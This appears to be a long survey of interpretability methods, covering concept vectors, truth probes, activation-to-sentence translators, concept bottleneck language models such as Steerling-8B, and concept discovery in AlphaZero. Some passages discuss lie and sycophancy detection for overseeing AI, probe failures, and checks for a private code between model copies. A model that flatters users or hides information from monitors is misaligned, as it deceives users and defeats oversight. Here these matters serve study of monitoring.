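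The comparison was slightly uneven. The other methods learned each concept from labelled texts, while the sparse autoencoders learned their directions without labels, and an automatic procedure named those directions afterwards. If a direction stands for "suspension bridges" but is named "San Francisco", the autoencoder scores lower because of the name. But the benchmark also took its list of concepts from those names, which favoured the autoencoders because every concept on the list was one that an autoencoder supposedly had.

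The training texts also have a confound, because OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and the Gemma model under test wrote the ones without it. A difference of means will therefore include any differences between the two models' prose. The difficult texts in the detection test partly control for this, because GPT-4o mini wrote those too. The steering test doesn't, since an answer can drift towards GPT-4o mini's style and still be relevant and fluent.

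Later work has challenged the ranking. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a direct reply, tests one of the same Gemma models on material from Stack Exchange forums and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Shone and Dunlap tested an even simpler method that uses a model's individual neurons, which need neither labels nor a learned dictionary. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

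If single neurons work this well, a model's own units may be closer to human concepts than researchers had assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, makes the strongest version of this claim. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of GoogLeNet, one of the image networks on which Kim and colleagues tested TCAV. Changing the architecture, but not the size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that the same is true of most neurons in very large models.

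### Does a truth vector work on new data?

A vector for "true" would be more useful for overseeing AI than one for bridges, but it is also easier to get wrong. A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" could learn whether a statement is true, or only whether its words usually go together. In the second case, it would wrongly label "Paris is not in France" as true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on negated ones, and suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It counts any result better than chance as a success, but a lie detector would need to do much better than chance.

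Probes do work on some new material. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Every probe had an area under the ROC curve above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked well on the other four.

The same probes failed to detect two special kinds of lying. One was sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on the other kind scored only about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which is worse than guessing. It tended to rank false statements above true ones, because the feature it had learned from its own data had the opposite relationship to truth elsewhere.

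Sycophancy was closer to the other types of truth in base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in models trained further as chat assistants. The further training seems to have moved sycophancy towards a direction of its own. A vector validated before this training may therefore need checking again afterwards.

How well a probe works on new data depends on how the data differ. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the truth direction carried over largely intact when the register (style of language) changed. It carried over much less well between datasets, even when both were collections of medical exam questions. Since the subject and task stayed the same, the probe must have relied partly on something specific to one collection.

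*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes for different tasks generally failed on each other's data and transferred only when their directions were similar. The paper describes most pairs as nearly orthogonal, but its threshold is a cosine similarity below 0.5, which allows angles as small as 60 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always much closer to perpendicular than that, so some of these pairs may overlap substantially.

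These failures don't prove that the models lack a general representation of truth. Two probes can each combine a shared truth direction with cues from their own dataset, and the cues may dominate. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives the same caution about its own results. But someone who has only a probe can't tell how much of its score comes from the shared direction.

Activation probes also struggle with long texts and conversations with many turns, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Taking the highest score over all tokens can make this worse. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, a text of 200 tokens would trigger at least one about 2% of the time, and a text of 20,000 tokens about 86%.

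### Translating activations into sentences

A concept vector detects only the concept that its maker chose. Other tools produce words for whatever an activation contains. One of these, the Jacobian lens, stays close to concept vectors. It averages derivatives from many positions in text to get one linear map per layer, and uses the map to read out the concepts that the layer represents. Some positions give very noisy derivatives, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, try to improve the lens by sorting the activations into clusters, computing a map for each, and combining the maps with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still a single linear map, but it more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

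Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use whole sentences instead. Their method involves two further copies of the language model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared error

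‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

No one labels any concepts, but the verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries of the text that led up to the activation, because without this step it writes nonsense. After this step alone, reconstructions from its sentences explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. After full training, they still explain only 60–80%.

One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text for Claude Opus 4.6 already mentioned "rabbit", the last word of the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in this text to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two activations to the model. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering succeeded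 only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before any Russian appeared. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The explanations also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific source that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The training objective helps to explain the errors, because it rewards explanations that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. For example, naming the wrong king of the right dynasty can still help the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente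 and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a false but related claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one.

They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. But people most need a translation for claims about what the model has inferred or is planning, and they can't check those by reading the input text, as they can with claims about the text itself.

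Research teams have reorganized their work around this trade-off. Nanda and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025 that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems where they could measure progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. The Anthropic team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable parts and explain how they interact, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

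Translating activations into text is proving easier, and the need for it is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

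## Can a language model be built to run on named concepts?

Concept vectors and tools that describe activations in sentences are used to interpret language models that are already trained. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) instead has concepts built in from the start. This is harder for language than for x-rays or photos of birds, because nobody can list every concept a model needs to choose the next word of any text, whereas ten findings are enough to grade a knee x-ray. Designers therefore combine a layer of named concepts with an unnamed part, and then have to keep the model from relying on the unnamed part alone.

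### Classifying text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, began with classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. They convert an existing language model into a CBM in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A second model turns every concept and every text into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the concept's score for that text.
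3. A correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a different class from the text's own.
4. A new concept layer on top of the language model learns to reproduce these scores.
5. A linear classifier predicts the class from the concept layer's positive outputs, with a penalty that favours using few concepts.

| Texts | Concepts | Ordinary model | CBM without correction | CBM with correction |
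|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 208 | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Business reviews | 248 | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News | 216 | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 476 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The correction step closes most of the gap, but it uses the review's correct label. Suppose a customer loves a restaurant but complains about the price. The review is positive, so the correction sets its "overpriced" score to zero. The unit then learns something closer to "negative review that mentions the price". De Santis and colleagues found the same weakness in an image method that looked for each concept only in certain classes. The accuracy gained in step 3 is therefore poor evidence that the concepts alone are enough for the task.

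Other tests give some evidence that the names are accurate. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the classifier, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model labelled 79% of those reviews as describing something as overpriced. Crowdworkers also rated how well the texts that most activated each unit matched its name. The average was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a rival method, although that method was trained on only 1,000 labelled texts per dataset.

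### Writing text

To build a model that generates text, Sun and colleagues placed the concept layer between the last layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B and the linear step that scores each possible next token. The linear step also receives the output of an unnamed layer that runs alongside the concept layer. Because of this side channel, the model could learn to predict tokens without using the concepts.

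To prevent this, they train a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed layer's output, while training the unnamed layer to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. With four kinds of news, the unnamed layer succeeds completely if the classifier gives each kind a probability of 25%.

Sun and colleagues tested steering by setting one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, then letting the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier judged whether the text belonged to the chosen class.

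| | Film reviews | Business reviews | News | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Detection accuracy | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Steering success | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering success without the opposing classifier | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Success expected by chance | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |

The model's concept detection was within one percentage point of that of an ordinary Llama model fine-tuned for the task. Removing the opposing classifier left detection about as good but made steering much worse. The concept units learned to recognize the concepts either way, but the model reliably used them to generate text only when the unnamed layer couldn't supply the same information.

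This control made the text somewhat less fluent. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for another language model to predict. On business reviews it was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model, and it was also higher on film reviews and news. They consider such differences unimportant because the perplexity of broken text can reach about 500.

The method also has two limits as a translation. First, the opposing classifier is linear, so the unnamed layer can keep information about a concept in a form that no linear classifier can detect, for example by encoding it in whether two variables are equal. Second, the concepts in these experiments were the datasets' own class labels. Four units can set the topic of a news story, but the choice of each word has to come from the unnamed layer.

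### The three parts of Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, has a far larger vocabulary of 33,732 named concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and writes text by filling in blocks of 64 tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes training it with the concepts from the beginning instead of adding them to a finished model.

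A concept module sits after the last of the model's 32 layers. It splits each token's activation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- The known part, k̂, is a sum of vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by a predicted strength between 0 and 1.
- The unknown part, û, is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels.
- The residual, ε, is whatever the other two parts leave over.

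The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones for each token. The last step is linear, so each part makes a separate contribution to the score of a possible output token y:

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Here W_y is the list of weights for that token. Suppose the concept "rivers" has a strength of 0.9, and the dot product of its vector with the weights for "water" is 2. Then "rivers" adds exactly 1.8 to the score for "water".

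Training combines the usual loss for predicting tokens with three others. The concept loss compares the known concepts with labels for short passages, usually of about 150 tokens. If k₁, k₂ and so on are a concept's strengths at the hidden tokens in a passage, its probability for the whole passage is

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

A high strength at a single token is enough to bring this close to 1. The model therefore learns from the labels which concepts a passage contains, but not which words express them.

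The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what remains of h after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalizes linear correlation between the known and unknown parts to reduce the information they share. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the parts add up in the output. But even if the parts are uncorrelated, the unknown part can still contain information about the named concepts.

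During the main training run, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unknown part, so they can't remove leakage through the named concepts. To limit this leakage, Madsen and colleagues replace the predicted concept strengths with the true labels before the last step, always at first and later half the time. In a smaller model, phasing out the labels completely didn't affect language ability, but it made the concept vectors fit their names much worse, with an average rating of about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. Steerling-8B has to work without labels once people use it, so they do phase them out, but only during a shorter second stage of training.

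### Who named the concepts?

The training set has more than a trillion tokens, too many for people to label, so Madsen and colleagues automated the labeling. A Mistral language model tagged 44 million passages, producing 14 million different tags. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, and the Mistral model helped to discard incoherent clusters, name the rest and merge duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to apply the resulting concepts to the whole training set.

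Its labels are rough. A language model rated their relevance to passages not used in training at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present and 2 means the connection is weak.

People also checked some of the names. They saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, and found a recognizable concept in 55% of their judgements. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other people 3.50. This suggests that the names are good summaries of the labelled passages, but it doesn't show that the variables inside Steerling-8B have the same meaning.

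The test of the variables themselves measures how well the tokens whose scores a concept's vector raises most fit the concept's name. The average rating in the final model was 3.81 out of 5. This is encouraging because no loss directly trained the vectors to raise fitting tokens during the main run. However, the ratings came from the same Mistral model that had written the tags and names, and the test covers only a concept's effect on the output, not when the concept becomes active.

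The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. That baseline is so low because the loss averages over all 33,732 concepts, and the labelling model assigned only about eight to each passage. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), provides better evidence. It reports an area under the ROC curve of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

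The unknown concepts get names only after training, from the tokens they promote. Researchers therefore have to interpret them, as they do the directions of a sparse autoencoder, though many of the names may be right. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples including British spelling, broken text encoding and words for "you" in six languages. On a coherence score computed from the model's representations, scores centred around 0.35–0.45 for known concepts and 0.20–0.30 for unknown ones, though a language model rated the two groups similarly.

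### How much do the named concepts contribute?

According to Guide Labs' announcement, over 84% of the contribution to each token's score comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues report 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after the second stage and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. All these figures combine the known concepts with three times as many unknown ones, so none of them gives the share that comes from concepts people chose and named.

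The formula adds up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs:

share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

These made-up contributions to one token's score all give the same share:

| Known | Unknown | Residual | Score | Module's share | Known concepts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 89% | 67% |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 89% | 11% |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 89% | 44% |

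In the third row, the known and unknown parts cancel out, leaving a score equal to the residual. The module can therefore have a high share whether the named concepts matter a great deal or hardly at all.

A contribution to one token's score may also have no effect on which token the model chooses. Suppose someone asks whether 391 is a prime number. The concept "number theory" might add 3 to the scores of both "yes" and "no". That would be a large part of each score, but the answer depends on the difference between the two scores, which would have to come from other contributions.

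Removing part of the model is a more direct test. Guide Labs dropped the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely mainly on the residual for those tasks, though the unknown concepts remained in place. Madsen and colleagues also tried training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without any residual. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and its loss was clearly worse throughout, so they kept the residual. Removing the unknown concepts as well would show how well the model performs with named concepts alone.

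### Does the cost shrink in larger models?

Interpretable models would be of limited use if the loss in ability grew with model size. Madsen and colleagues compared diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, they trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets. They conclude that the concept module reduces performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale.

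The offset they call fixed is a shift in the exponents of their scaling curves, not a constant gap in loss. In their fits, ten times more compute cuts loss by about 13% for ordinary left-to-right models and about 15% for those with concepts. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. So the models with concepts were catching up over the range tested.

Madsen and colleagues think this is because every model has the same list of concepts, whatever its size. The concept module holds about 89% of the parameters in the smallest design but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so it handicaps small models more than large ones. This supports the claim that the handicap doesn't grow with model size, but the curves probably exaggerate how fast larger models would continue to improve.

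The range of compute is also narrower than the three orders of magnitude the paper describes. The models with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 31, and those without used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest amount in the study. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly close for such a large extrapolation, and much closer than the 2.25 from a simple straight-line fit. This shows that the loss of a concept model is predictable, but measuring how much the concepts affect the loss at this size would require an ordinary model trained on the same data.

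Comparisons with other companies' models are less exact because the data and designs differ. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with two to sixteen times as much compute, had averages from 48.2% to 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, and five comparable models averaged about 45%.

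The concept measures improved with compute in both families. Concept loss and the correlation between the known and unknown parts fell, the module's share grew, and the vectors fit their names better. But the improvement wasn't steady during Steerling-8B's training. The correlation rose sharply in the last third of the main run, fell in the second stage, and nearly doubled when the model learned to follow instructions.

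Madsen and colleagues conclude that, by these four measures, models become easier to understand as they grow. But the measures cover only the concept module. As a model grows, the module's share of its parameters falls towards 1%, and more of the computation takes place in layers that the measures don't cover.

### What does a linear last step guarantee?

Training a layer to match concept labels may make it look interpretable without making the model's reasoning any clearer. The earlier layers could compute the next word by some other means and also produce concept strengths that match the labels. The listed concepts would then be closer to topic tags than to an explanation of how the model predicted the word.

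Guide Labs' main argument against this is that the model computes its output from the concepts. Unlike a probe's direction, each concept vector in Steerling-8B is a term in the sum that produces each score, so editing it changes the score by a known amount. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier announcement, described this as forcing predictions through the concept module.

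That is true of the arithmetic, and it is an advantage over a probe. But the same arithmetic would work for any vectors. Take an activation of (4, 3) and call the vector (1, 2) "Roman law". The remainder is (3, 1), and the two vectors' contributions to every score add up exactly. Changing the amount of "Roman law" also changes each score by exactly the predicted amount. None of this shows that the name is correct or that the model had anything to do with Roman law.

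"Forcing" is also too strong a word, because the residual is whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original activation. After training, unless someone edits a concept, the model's output is the same as if the module were removed and h went straight to the last step. The concepts can still shape the model during training, when the designers replace predicted concepts with true ones and sometimes drop the residual. But this constrains the model less than the design of Koh and colleagues' x-ray model, which had no residual.

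The position of the module matters too. The x-ray model produced its concepts before its judgement, whereas Steerling-8B produces them after all 32 layers, when only one multiplication remains. If Steerling-8B works out that 391 is 17 × 23, it must do so before the concepts appear, or in text that it writes and then processes again. The concept list may show that number theory was involved, but not how the model found the factors.

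Madsen and colleagues accept part of this. They define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, such as how much a concept adds to a score, and don't claim that people can understand every part of the network. They also accept that a concept called "sports" could carry hidden information about gender. The numbers would still be correct, but the name wouldn't describe everything the concept represents.

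Their steering experiments test whether the earlier layers use the concepts the way the last step does, by adding a concept's vector to the activations in those layers. If the whole network represented the concept along that direction, the concept module should raise the concept's strength. After the main training run, it often did not. For roughly a third of less common concepts, the strength stayed near zero no matter how much of the vector they added. The concept module therefore did not always detect a concept from the vector that the last step used to write about it.

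They fixed much of this with extra training on about 400 million tokens with labels for individual words. One loss rewarded the module for detecting an added concept, and another rewarded the model for writing words typical of that concept. On a test modelled on *AxBench*, steering scores rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2 over the second stage. Prompting the earlier version of the model to write about the concept had scored 1.16.

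So steering became reliable because the designers trained for it, not because of the linear last step alone. A control like the one Park used for images would help settle how much the names matter. It would involve training a second model with the concept labels shuffled among passages. If that model had the same language ability and its concept module contributed a similar share of each prediction, neither measure would be evidence that the original model runs on the concepts in its list.

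## What happens when a model has concepts that people lack?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof itself only as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs.

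The certified proof settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true without explaining why. A checking program only compares each step with the rules of logic. The people who certified the proof had to understand the concepts used to state the hypothesis, but they didn't need to understand the ideas that connect the proof's 17 million lines. In their announcement, they look forward to work that will explain those ideas. *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that a complete human explanation was still missing on November 25.

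The new ideas may be combinations of familiar ones, or mathematicians may need new concepts to follow them. CAVs and CBMs are little help in finding new concepts, because both start from a concept that someone can already name. Chess is a good place to study other methods, since machines have played it better than people for decades.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations before choosing a move.

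In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether human chess concepts appear in AlphaZero's network. They defined each concept with a formula instead of a set of examples. The formula for "bishop pair", for example, gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many formulas came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written human chess knowledge into its code, and McGrath and colleagues added 116 of their own. They computed each concept's value for 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games and trained linear probes to predict it from the network's activations. They repeated this for every layer at many stages of training to see when and where the probes could predict each concept.

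The probes predicted many concepts well, though not perfectly. They did much worse on the raw board position and on the untrained network, so training had made the information easier to extract. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps. After that, it rose quickly over the first ten layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in piece counts. By 128,000 steps, the weights for pawns, knights and other pieces had come close to the values beginners learn.

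This is good evidence that a network can arrive at human concepts without human labels, although probes show only correlation. The match has gaps, though. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations as AlphaZero grew stronger, then harder. Its score for material, the total value of the pieces, also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. AlphaZero may have developed a different concept of a threat, or its later layers may have dropped information that was no longer needed, and a probe for the human concept can't distinguish between these explanations.

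McGrath and colleagues found a pattern when they examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange of pieces. Stockfish has separate code for following exchanges to the end, so its score doesn't need to account for them. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network probably has to account for what happens next. The probe's errors reflected a real difference between the two systems, but someone who knew chess had to examine the positions to find it.

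McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring parts without using labels. Most of the parts they found in the later layers remain unexplained.

### Deriving a concept nobody has labelled

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched those later layers for concepts that people lack. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that should be useful for some task and contain nothing irrelevant. It assumes that the network represents each concept as a direction.

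Nobody can collect examples of an unknown concept, so the method takes its contrasts from AlphaZero's own search. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and weaker lines that it rejects. The method assumes that some concept is more present in the better line. If z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the better line, and z⁻ₜ the activation at the same point in a weaker one, it looks for the vector v that minimizes

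|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

while satisfying

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Minimizing the sum favours vectors with few nonzero entries, which should keep out irrelevant information. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. As written, these conditions also allow v = 0, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides.

Suppose the activations after the first and second moves are (3, 1) and (4, 2.5) in the better line, and (1, 2) and (3, 2) in the weaker line. With a minimum gap of 1, the solution is v = (1, 0). The better line then scores 3 and 4, and the weaker line scores 1 and 3. The second activation can't separate the lines on its own, because it is lower in the better line after one move and higher after two.

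The 2023 preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* tests this approach on human-labelled concepts. At one late layer, the inequalities held for 99% of new examples of concepts about pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Pushing the activations along the vector for a strategic theme could help AlphaZero's network solve puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these directions influenced its moves.

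### Two filters

Many of the vectors found without labels represent familiar ideas or apply to a single position, so Schut and colleagues kept only those that passed two filters.

One filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected positions where the same inequalities hold, called prototypes. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of test positions. The researchers trained it to match the final version's moves on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

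Students trained on prototypes improved far more than the others. But they also improved more on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill. Agreement with the teacher is also a limited measure of usefulness, because learning the teacher's bad habits would increase agreement too.

The other filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions from each set:

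novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a vector only if this was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the filters left fewer than 2% of the candidates.

The activations gave some reason to expect new concepts in these layers. At one layer, they varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the human positions were slightly more varied as raw input. But this comparison is based on which positions arise in games, and that is only an indirect guide to what players know. Grandmasters may understand an idea that rarely appears on the board because their opponents prevent it. Conversely, the filter might reject a new way of seeing ordinary positions.

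### Teaching grandmasters

Four of the world's best players took part in the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first chose moves for four prototypes of each concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions, and finally tried four new prototypes per concept. Nobody told them which positions illustrated the same concept. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it.

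| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal article prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points beside it fits 7 of 16.)

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. But the changes must be whole numbers, and any set that fits their counts gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than reported.

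A bigger weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. Other grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did, and then taken the same final test. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues note that the lessons may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers assigned positions to the two tests at random, but with only four per test, one set could easily have been harder. They call the study a proof of concept.

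In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero's line first moved the bishop to g5, attacking a knight and provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen in a later variation. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and improved from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two.

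Provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen are both old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues think the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines them, but they admit it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The players may therefore have learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves without gaining a concept they could explain to someone else.

In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) compares concepts that people lack to the Dutch word "gezellig", which has no English equivalent but is related to "fun" and "warmth". To find similar relations in chess, Schut used regression to link AlphaZero's concepts to human ones that appear in the same positions. The concept in the bishop puzzle is linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. In two examples, student networks that had learned one concept did better on linked concepts than on unlinked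 ones. But 29% of all possible links were significant, so a single link is weak evidence of what a concept means.

### Why chess is a favourable case

Winning means the same thing for human players and AlphaZero. The 2021 preprint of McGrath and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* also lists another advantage of chess, which is that people can ultimately verify the truth about each position. If a grandmaster doubts one of AlphaZero's moves, they can play on from it or check it with another engine. It was therefore reasonable to mark the puzzles by AlphaZero's choices.

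The Riemann proof has the same advantage. People could be sure of the result before they understood it, so they can study the proof knowing they won't waste effort on a mistake.

No such check exists for most of what people value. Suppose a model had its own concept of a good school and taught it to four experienced head teachers through examples. If their judgements then moved closer to the model's, that would show they had learned the concept, but not that it was worth learning, because no engine can simulate a child's education and measure the outcome. The teachers would have to judge the concept partly by their existing ideas of a good school, which may be what the new concept is meant to correct.

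### When known concepts stop making sense together

Chess players knew that AlphaZero had learned something they hadn't, because it kept winning. In other fields, people may not realize that they are missing a concept. Parisini and colleagues look for a sign of this, which they call concept frustration.

They illustrate it with someone who believes that the Earth is flat and describes places by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But when a traveller goes deep underground on a round Earth, both distances shrink, because the route around a smaller sphere is shorter. The person can make sense of this only with a concept of depth.

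To test for this in a model, Parisini and colleagues compare three directions in the activations. Two are the directions a CBM uses for known concepts, a and b. The third, d, comes from a sparse autoencoder, which finds directions without labels. The three are frustrated if

sign of sim(a, b) ≠ sign of [sim(a, d) × sim(b, d)]

where sim is a similarity between −1 and 1. For example, let a and b have a similarity of −0.5 to each other, and −0.6 and −0.7 to d. Both known concepts fall as d rises, so one would expect them to move together, but they move in opposite directions. The product is 0.42, which is also the size of the frustration. The score for a pair of known concepts is the largest value that any of the autoencoder's directions gives.

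The ordinary angle between two directions won't do as the similarity, because much of what a model represents has nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a separate network without a bottleneck on the same task. They record how its output responds to small changes in the activations, mainly for inputs where it is unsure. If F is the matrix that summarizes these responses, then

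sim(a, b) = aᵀFb / √(aᵀFa × bᵀFb)

Moving along a direction matters only to the extent that it changes the network's output. This requires a network that responds to different features for different inputs. If it always responded along the same direction, every similarity would be 1 or −1 and the signs could never conflict.

The score is meaningful only in comparison, because three arrows in a plane at 120 degrees to one another are already frustrated, and a larger autoencoder offers more chances of finding such a direction. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, the score was significantly higher for the round Earth. A version of the score based on ordinary angles showed no significant difference.

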